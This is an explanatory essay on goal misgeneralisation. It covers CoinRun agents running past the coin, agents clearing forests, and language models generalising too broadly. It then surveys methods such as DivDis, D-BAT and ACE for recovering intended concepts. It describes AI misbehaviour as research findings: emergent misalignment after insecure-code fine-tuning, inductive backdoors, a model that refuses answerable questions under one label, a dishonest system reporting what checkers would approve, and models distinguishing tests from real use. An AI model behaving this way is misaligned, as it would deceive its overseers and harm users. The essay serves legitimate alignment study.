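A classifier with the wrong rule mislabels a poodle, but the label has no effect until somebody uses it. An agent chooses one action after another, such as the moves in a video game. Engineers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require showing them the right moves. The designers write a reward function that scores what happens after each move, and training adjusts the network's weights so that it collects more reward. Researchers call the resulting way of choosing actions a policy. Several different goals can earn the same rewards in training, just as different rules can fit the same labels.

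### Two goals that earn the same rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let R be the reward that the designers intended, E the situations in which the agent trains, and E′ the new ones it meets later. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π(R) be a policy that collects as much R as possible. The agent's goal misgeneralises if there is another reward function, R′, for which

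in E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R)

In training, the agent acts as somebody pursuing either goal would. In the new situations it acts as only a pursuer of R′ would.

This is close to the thesis about dogs. R corresponds to the concept, and R′ corresponds to a separating rule carried over to a wider environment.

The agent must also stay competent in E′. To test this, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were seeking a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device", a fixed table of responses to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. A path to the goal's old location was far more likely to come from a goal-seeker, while one that mostly wandered at random was more than ten times as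 likely to come from a device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small grids, so for larger games the researchers judge competence by watching the agent.

Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in E′, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do so. Otherwise the failure is a lack of skill. They use "goal" to describe what the behaviour achieves, so their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or have anything like a desire.

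### What changes when a system acts on its rule

An agent gets reward only for what it does, whereas a classifier gets a label for every training picture, whatever it outputs. If the agent gets into the habit of running right early in training, it won't discover what it would have earned by turning back, so its training data can lack the evidence that would correct the habit.

One game that Rohin Shah and colleagues built shows how such a gap arises. The agent earns a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on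 long games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because their training had included situations without monsters.

The agent itself created the situation in which its goal went wrong. A classifier trained on photos of wolves in snow has no influence over whether it is later shown a wolf on grass. But an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, so pursuing the learned goal R′ may lead it directly to cases where R′ conflicts with the intended goal R.

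Armstrong's *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* illustrates this with nail factories. If every factory makes 5-gram nails, the total weight of its output is a good measure of its productivity. A factory that ships 10 tonnes a month has made two million nails, and one that ships a tonne has made 200,000. But if somebody starts paying the factories by weight, the managers of the first factory can switch to half-kilogram spikes, ship 20 tonnes and collect twice the money for 40,000 nails that hardly anyone can use. Heavy nails weren't in E, and nobody would have made them if weight had remained only a measurement.

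The factory's payment rule was wrong, whereas the agent with the shields learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the factory's kind of failure goal misspecification. Its example is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Langosco and colleagues point out that the two failures can usually be told apart by the reward received. The nail factory is paid in full for its spikes, but an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

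An agent can enter E′ just by becoming more skilled. In another game by Rohin Shah and colleagues, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, it never came close to running out of trees, so it needed to improve in the same way whether the goal was "chop sustainably" or "chop as fast as possible". Once it was good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

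### The coin at the end of the level

The original experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the monsters skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

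The number of coins collected is a poor guide to what an agent is doing here, because anyone running right will bump into a good many coins on the way. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which might look like partial success. A crude policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers think that the agent may have gained the extra 3.6 points just by surviving longer, and in one recorded level it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. (Their own company's algorithm, which gets one extra piece of information from a person, reached 71.70%.)

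Langosco and colleagues also varied how often they moved the coin during training. Moving it in just 2% of the levels, about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. The effect is surprisingly large given how little reward was at stake. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of the levels where it has been moved, as the crude policy did, the agent loses less than 1% of the available reward.

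In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show when a few conflicting levels may not be enough. They scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing R′ can reduce the agent's R. They assume that training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues R′ perfectly loses at most 1 in each conflicting level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training may settle on that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for any tendency of the network to learn one goal rather than another. In CoinRun, either ε must have been small or the coin must have been easy for the network to learn.

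Conflicting cases were less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent learned to go to the top right corner when the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Levels with the cheese near the corner corrected the agent only slightly because going to the corner still brought it close to the cheese, whereas a randomly placed coin can be far from the right-hand wall.

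### Several wrong goals in one agent

"Run to the right" and "go to the end wall" are different goals, but they lead to the same behaviour in every training level. The researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's network has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, where the coin had been in training, and dropped once the agent had passed through. Adding or removing the coin in 950 images from different stages of a level made no clear difference to the estimates. So the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", the actor had learned "move right", and neither had learned "get the coin".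 Asking which of these was the goal of the whole system would be misleading, and Armstrong's definition answers that question only in terms of the agent's behaviour.

An unintended goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. In a game with keys and chests, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

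Some agents keep pursuing the wrong goal even when they have information that it is wrong. Rohin Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points each time, even though its input included its past reward. Its skill at following the partner led it to score lower than an agent that stood still, which would have scored about zero.

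### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

CoinRun shows that a goal can misgeneralise, but designers also want to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find out how training affects this. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some trained with a distractor in the maze that gave no reward.

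In each test game, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 games with every pair.

The agents mostly behaved consistently when faced with a green ring and a blue circle, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, so that a larger gap in scores means a more reliable preference. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. An agent's wrong goal is therefore usually orderly enough to study, at least in these mazes.

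Shape generally mattered more than colour, with crosses mattering most and black, the colour of the walls, least. The researchers attribute this to the type of network, which had also favoured shape in earlier studies. But the agents of Langosco and colleagues, which also used networks of this general type, favoured colour. After training on a yellow diagonal line, they chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The preference seems to depend on the objects and on details of the network, so it can't be assumed for a new game.

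Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but made little difference when they did not.

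### How the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's features are a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The value of the object to the agent, and the probability P that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

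v = φ · Sw

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

S is a table of numbers that allows the network to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect another. Training raises P, but a second term, with strength τ, keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. With only the goal in the maze, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ

The last factor gives the direction of the change, which depends only on the current goal's features. The first factor reaches zero when v reaches 1/τ. Learning then stops, regardless of which features produced that value, much as a shortcut feature can leave a classifier with no training signal for learning other features.

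A simplified version, which can be worked out by hand, reproduces the main findings. In this version, every feature is equally easy to learn and features don't interact, so an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. All values start at 0, and learning stops when the goal is worth 4. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so a second stage of training on the red cross adds only 2 more, 1 to red and 1 to cross.

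| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent in the second row was most recently trained to reach red crosses and reliably does so. But it values a red cross at 4 and a red diamond at 5, so in a maze with both it would choose the diamond about 73% of the time. Its designers wouldn't notice this preference if they tested it only with red crosses. Brown and Young saw something like this in their training records. Agents usually did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

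The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. The gap between predicted and observed choices, where 0 would be perfect, was 0.151 for the model and 0.368 for random guessing. No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have achieved a gap smaller than 0.125. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than guessing did.

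When the model used only the last stage of training, the gap grew to 0.204. When it used both stages but not their order, the gap was 0.153, hardly worse than for the full model. Earlier training therefore matters a lot for predicting an agent's goals, while the order of the stages adds little on average, though it matters in particular cases. The researchers trained each agent only once, with one kind of network, and in mazes where adding up colour and shape makes sense. It is harder to identify the separate features of a goal like "be helpful".

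### Language models that learn more than the lesson

Language models can fail in the same way without any reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. Every example had fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before you answer".

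Gopher followed a shallower rule than its users wanted, but later experiments found models learning much broader rules than their examples showed. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance naming the telegraph as a recent invention. The examples fit "use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" equally well. Because the model had read a great deal of history, it had one more way to generalise wrongly than a model that knew no history.

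Betley and others had earlier reported an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that was helpful and harmless until researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it praised dictators and recommended crimes. Most of the effect disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, so the difference must come from what the code suggests about its writer in each context.

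In the same study, researchers traced the effect to a few directions in the model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had not been trained on the insecure code, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can select a character the model already represents, rather than build a new one.

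The percentages don't apply to other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models on thirteen sets of training examples and finds that the rate depends on the examples, the model and the training set-up. It also separates real changes in behaviour from loss of ability, since a damaged model can give alarming answers too. The change in behaviour still tends to be systematic. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that link it to coherent shifts in the activations, and adds that it can occur when harmful examples are only a small part of all the model's training data.

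### Training that chooses between ready-made policies

If a model can already act as several characters, training might simply change which one it acts as. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which this happens. They put the label A or B before each multiple-choice question from a standard science test, then fine-tuned a small language model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

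Next they used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model then nearly always introduced itself as Alice. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The model could still answer the questions, since its 63% under label A nearly matched the 65% it got before any of this training. It had learned which character earned the reward, and that character refuses to answer under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

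The researchers' equations show what happens when two policies do equally well in training. Suppose the model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and that wᵢ is set by a score that training can raise or lower. Let rᵢ be the average reward of that policy and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent then changes the score at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. Two policies tied for the highest reward have the same rᵢ − r̄, so the one with the larger wᵢ gains faster, and the ratio between them keeps growing as long as any worse policy remains. Under complete correlation, a policy that pursues the intended goal earns the same reward as one that pursues R′, so whichever starts with the larger wᵢ increases its lead. In a language model, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning would determine which one that is.

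A further experiment labelled questions by year. The model started with policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 mostly moved it to the policy that stopped at 2025, and training on 2026 moved it to the one that stopped at 2026. Each update corrected the refusals that the trainers could see but not those for the following year, and the model never answered a question labelled 2027.

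Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in these failures. None of the available policies answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not have produced one that did. They say that natural failures may look different. But the effect also appeared when they replaced the two artificial labels with two different tests, and when they used a model with 27 billion weights instead of one billion.

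### Does understanding a goal settle what a model pursues?

The CoinRun agents learned about coins only from the game. A large language model can explain what a coin is, what people use it for, and why somebody told to fetch one shouldn't run past it. An optimist can argue that this removes most of the problem, because the model already has the human concept and applies it to the same things people do, so the designers only have to name the goal. Armstrong's belief that a system with a good model of the world could easily find the idea of real, happy people is in line with this argument.

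The experiment with insecure code gives the optimist some support. Saying what the code was for changed how the model generalised from it, and a few words could do this only because the model understood them. The directions present before fine-tuning also support the optimist, because they suggest that training tends to use an existing concept when one fits.

A pessimist replies that a model can understand a goal perfectly while something else drives its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare trained agents with humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants but who care more about things like food and love. Biologists understand reproductive fitness very well, but few make it their goal. The comparison is weaker for language models, which helps the optimist, because people's drives were in place long before anyone had the concept of fitness, whereas a language model has the concept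 of a coin before anyone rewards it for fetching one. If goals that come first tend to persist, as in the mazes, this order could matter a great deal.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more exact version of the pessimist's argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining, because nobody measured that. The system may still be able to work it out. An honest system would report its best estimate, while another might report whatever the people checking it would judge to be true. Both get full marks in training if the checkers make no mistakes there.

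Friedl and colleagues prove that a feedback-based training method that considers only the system's behaviour cannot guarantee the honest system, even when all the feedback in training is correct. They assume that the system makes the best possible choices under every change to its environment, so even the dishonest system has a model of both the sunshine and the checkers. Like the theorem about conflicting levels, theirs shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, so pretraining might still favour the honest system.

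Human text contains the concepts that designers want, but it also contains others, such as pleasing an examiner or the nineteenth century, and a model trained on it can use any of them to fit its rewards. Understanding the intended goal makes it one of the goals the model could learn, and probably one of the likelier ones. But Gopher surely had the knowledge to work out 6 + 2, and its instructions said when to answer, yet it still asked its question. This shows that a model can follow a pattern in the examples over a goal stated in the instructions. Gopher is an old model, though, and its successors follow instructions far better, so its failure is little evidence of how often this still happens.

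### What would tell the two positions apart

Researchers could test whether naming the goal helps by training three groups of language-model agents on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. All three groups would get the same rewards, but the instructions would say "get the coin" for one group, "go to the right-hand end" for another, and use a made-up word for the third. The researchers would then move the coin. If the name determines which goal the agents learn, the group told to get the coin should turn back for it, and better-informed models should do so more reliably. If all three groups still go to the right-hand end, the name made no difference.

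The researchers would need to repeat the test at several points during training, because the influence of the instructions could fade. The agent may well follow them at first, but running right always earns the reward, so training doesn't require it to keep reading them.

Researchers could also ask each agent what its instructions meant and where it should have gone. If an agent that runs to the wall answers wrongly, it may have misunderstood, but if it correctly explains that it should have fetched the coin, it would be the case the pessimist describes. The CoinRun agents of 2022 couldn't answer such questions.

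A good result would still be hard to interpret. Everybody can see where the coin is, so an agent that does whatever its checkers would approve of would fetch it too. To distinguish that agent from one with the intended goal, the test needs questions that the researchers can answer but that the agent has good reason to believe they can't. This is getting harder to arrange because, as Barzdukas and colleagues note, there is already extensive evidence that leading models can tell an artificial test from real use.

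The theorem about honesty covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so researchers can also examine its activations. They could find the directions that represent what a checker would think, remove them, and see whether the model's answers change where the checker would be wrong. This test would resemble the experiment that removed the harmful character during fine-tuning. It would need good controls, because Marks and Tegmark pushed a model towards calling false statements true using a direction derived from text unrelated to truth.

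## Methods for finding the intended concept among rules that fit

Ordinary training returns a single policy or classifier, without the alternatives that fit the training data equally well. If people could compare the alternatives, they could often pick the intended one. For example, anyone who watched one CoinRun agent turn back for the coin and another run on to the wall could say which behaviour the designers wanted. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to produce more than one rule, where every rule fits the training labels but the rules disagree about some new, unlabelled items. Somebody then uses a little extra information, such as the correct label for a wolf on grass, to choose between them.

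Picking the best of several networks works better when they are trained to differ than when they are trained independently. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed every image in which the bird and background conflicted from the Waterbirds training data. Two independently trained networks got 34.8% of the worst group right, and using extra labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. When they trained two rules to differ, the better one got 82.4% of that group right.

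### Two ways to reward disagreement

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network with two heads, which are separate last layers that share all the earlier ones. Both heads learn the training labels. On the unlabelled pictures, the loss includes the mutual information between the heads' outputs, which measures how much one output reveals about the other and is zero when they are statistically independent. Another penalty discourages each head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

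The researchers aimed for independence because two rules can disagree on every input and still depend on the same feature. For example, one head could label every new snowy picture "wolf" while the other labels it "fox", and neither label would depend on the animal.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, nevertheless reward outright disagreement in their method, D-BAT. They first train one network in the usual way, which normally learns the simplest feature. They then train a second network to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first about the unlabelled items. If the networks give an item probabilities p and q of being a wolf, the penalty is

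−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give different labels. The penalty is 1.71 if both networks give the item a 90% chance of being a wolf, and falls to zero only if they are certain to give different labels.

The method raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on handwritten digits whose colours always matched their labels in training but were random in testing. On images with a digit above a car or truck, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

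Pagliardini and colleagues point out that a badly chosen set of unlabelled images can create a new shortcut. If the new images are easy to tell from the training images, the second network can use the old feature for the training images and reverse its answers for the new ones. It would then reach a low loss without learning anything useful.

### How ACE chooses where to disagree

Two concepts that coincide in training usually still agree on many new items. An animal rule and a background rule should give the same answer for every wolf on snow, however many wolves on grass there are. Daniels and colleagues therefore designed their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to make the heads disagree on only some of the new items. The user must set a minimum for the mix rate, which is their term for the share of new items on which the concepts disagree. Training then repeats the following steps.

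1. Both heads train on a batch of labelled items.
2. For each item in a batch of unlabelled ones, the program multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each kind of disagreement.
3. It selects the items with the highest chance of each kind. The assumed minimum mix rate determines how many.
4. It treats those disagreements as if they were correct labels and trains each head to give its own answer more confidently.

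Suppose the labelled pictures show wolves on snow and foxes on grass, and a batch of eight new pictures contains one wolf on grass and one fox on snow. The mix rate is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose also that both heads' outputs still depend mostly on the background, but head A's depend slightly more on the animal.

| New picture | Head A, chance of "wolf" | Head B, chance of "wolf" | A "wolf", B "fox" | A "fox", B "wolf" |
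|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Wolf on snow, 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Wolf on snow, 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Fox on grass, 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fox on grass, 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Fox on grass, 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Fox on snow | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

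With a minimum of 0.25, the program looks for at least two disagreements among the eight pictures, split equally by default between the two kinds. It selects the wolf on grass for "A wolf, B fox" (0.38) and the fox on snow for "A fox, B wolf" (0.34). This trains head A towards the correct animal in both pictures and head B towards the background.

The loss is the sum of −log of the probability that each head gives to each of its assigned labels. It starts at −log 0.45 − log 0.85 − log 0.40 − log 0.85 = 2.04. If each head becomes 90% confident in its assigned labels, the loss falls to 0.42. Training has then turned a small accidental difference between the heads into two separate rules, without anyone labelling any of the eight pictures.

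If the user had set the minimum to 0.5, the program would have selected two pictures for each kind of disagreement, adding wolves on snow 2 and 3. It would have trained head A to call one of them a fox and head B to call the other a fox, although the animal and the background both indicate a wolf. A minimum above the true mix rate does damage by forcing errors like these.

Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled pictures or texts in most of their tests. On data with equal numbers of each kind of conflict, a minimum of 0.5 selects 16 items for each kind and a minimum of 0.1 selects three. They prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss if the minimum is no higher than the true rate, but the proof applies to the whole data set rather than to each batch. If the true rate is 0.1, a random batch of 64 has about a 37% chance of containing fewer than three conflicts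 of a given kind, so even a correct minimum will sometimes force the heads to disagree about the wrong item.

The researchers start the minimum at zero and raise it after each pass through the data, so early training selects only the clearest disagreements. They also hope that confident disagreement will keep the boundary between "wolf" and "fox" away from dense groups of similar pictures. This assumes that few items lie near the boundaries of human concepts, and they cite Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis in support.

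### What each method assumes about the new data

In the batch of eight, a perfect animal rule and a perfect background rule would disagree about two pictures. The table shows the number of disagreements that minimises each method's loss when both rules assign probability 1 to their answers and each labels half of the pictures as wolves.

| Method | Disagreements at which the loss can be zero |
|---|---|
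| ACE with a minimum of 0.25 | 2 or more, with at least one of each kind |
| DivDis | 4 |
| D-BAT | 8 |

DivDis favours pairs of rules whose predictions on new data are statistically independent. If each rule labels half the new pictures as wolves, independent rules disagree on half of them. DivDis therefore suits a mix rate (the share of new items on which the two rules conflict) of 0.5, though the ideal rate changes if one label is more common. D-BAT favours rules that disagree on every new item, so it suits a mix rate of 1.0. At a mix rate of 0.25, both methods penalise the correct pair of rules because the two disagree on only a quarter of the items.

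To test this, Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 on six data sets with complete correlations. One was an artificial grid of points, and two paired a handwritten digit with a piece of clothing or a vehicle. The other three were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with all conflicting training examples removed. They measured how accurately each method's two heads matched both concepts and compared the results with ordinary training.

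Averaged over the six data sets, ACE with a minimum of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but became less accurate as the mix rate rose. ACE with a minimum of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below 0.5. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as expected from the mathematics.

ACE's lead over D-BAT is harder to interpret. The researchers weighted D-BAT's disagreement penalty between 0.1 and 0.3 on five of the six data sets, although they report that D-BAT's inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They chose the weights without labels from the new data, which is realistic, but better tuning might have raised D-BAT's scores. They also used the test labels to match heads to concepts, so the scores measure how good the candidates were but not how hard it is to choose between them.

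Having to guess the mix rate is a serious weakness, because someone with only unlabelled pictures can't count the conflicts. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several minimums and taking the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. A minimum that is too high should raise the loss, since the heads can't easily disagree where both concepts agree. The loss gave a very strong signal on the artificial images and a moderate one on the photographs. However, they used the true mix rates and test results to choose the largest acceptable increase in loss.

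ACE can also help when the training data already contain a few conflicting cases. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, ACE with a minimum of 0.5 got 70.9% of the worst group right, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. DivDis's result varied by about eight points between runs, so the difference between it and ACE doesn't mean much. But ACE was clearly better at separating the two concepts, since its other head identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, against 72.9% for DivDis.

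Some of ACE's inventors work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research and has applied for a patent on the method. It is therefore especially important for independent researchers to confirm the inventors' comparisons.

### An outside test of DivDis and D-BAT

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, who did not invent DivDis or D-BAT, tested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). They did not test ACE because Daniels and colleagues had not yet published their paper. They found the same dependence on the mix rate, and accuracy on the images of digits and vehicles fell by up to 30 percentage points when the rate moved away from each method's best setting.

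Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of network. On Waterbirds without conflicting training cases, and on photos of household objects, changing from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. With its second-best network, DivDis classified 49.4% of the worst group of birds correctly, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues had reported. The best network differed between the two data sets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which network would work.

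In one experiment with D-BAT, which network did better depended on the unlabelled pictures the researchers used. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With the same training data but different unlabelled pictures, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two candidates, and they proved that disagreement alone can't guarantee a good candidate. For example, suppose there are two new animals, both dogs. One rule accepts only the first, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Every pair of rules disagrees about at least one animal, yet no rule gets more than half of them right. In general, for N new items there can be 2N − 1 rules that all fit the training labels, disagree with each other about at least half of the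 new items, and do no better than chance.

So these methods still depend on the network's bias toward some features over others. Training two heads to disagree can steer the second away from relying on the snow, but the network's bias determines whether it then relies on the animal or on something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues list this as a limitation of ACE, whose heads may come to disagree because of unrelated features.

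### Choosing between the candidates

Once the candidates include a good rule, a few labels can be enough to choose it. Lee and colleagues rank the new items by how strongly the heads disagree, ask a person to label the highest-ranked ones, and keep the head that gets more of them right. One label was enough for the images of digits and vehicles. On Waterbirds and CelebA without conflicting training cases, DivDis with four labels did better than both last-layer retraining with 128 labels and ordinary training with 128 extra conflicting examples.

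Asking about disputed items saves a lot of effort when conflicts are rare. At a mix rate of 0.1, a person labelling random items needs ten labels on average to find one that distinguishes the concepts. But a single label can mislead if the heads are imperfect. If the better head is right about 80% of the disputed items, we would choose it 80% of the time using one label, and 94% of the time using a majority vote over five independent labels.

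The standard way of choosing what to label is to train one classifier and ask people to label the items it classifies with the least confidence. According to *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), this fails when the classifier has learned a shortcut, because it can be highly confident about items it gets wrong. A classifier that relies on snow might give a 99% probability that a fox on snow is a wolf, so this method would never select that picture for labelling. However, two classifiers that use different features would label it differently.

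Comparing rules in this way is an old idea in learning theory. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes CAL, a 1994 algorithm that requests labels only for items on which the remaining rules disagree. The number of labels it needs depends on how much of the data nearly correct rules disagree on. The theory covers every rule in a specified class, whereas DivDis and ACE produce only two or a few candidates.

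People may also be able to choose between classifiers without labelling anything. In Leask and colleagues' tank experiment, the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one relied on brightness and the other on the tank. Lee and colleagues displayed the parts of an image that each head used, and saw that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. This worked even with a training image on which both heads gave the same answer.

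### An agent with two candidate rewards

Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun in 2023, using reward functions as the candidates instead of labels for pictures. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right, received no reward, and stored the first 50 steps of each level. ACE used pairs of successive images and a record of the agent's moves to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

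A "prudent" agent was trained to maximise the average of both rewards, so it needed no help from a person. For another agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each reward and picked the one with the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The table compares these agents with the two from the original test.

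| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Each agent's score comes from 50,000 test levels, so random variation among the levels can account for only a few tenths of a percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between training runs. The ACE agent also practised in the new levels, which could have improved its general skill there. In a fairer comparison, the standard agent would get the same practice while being rewarded for going right.

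Practice alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the ACE agent turned back for the coin in a recorded level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels, so the title's claim to have solved the problem is too strong. Moving the coin in a few training levels also reduces the failure, but designers have to know beforehand that the coin's position matters.

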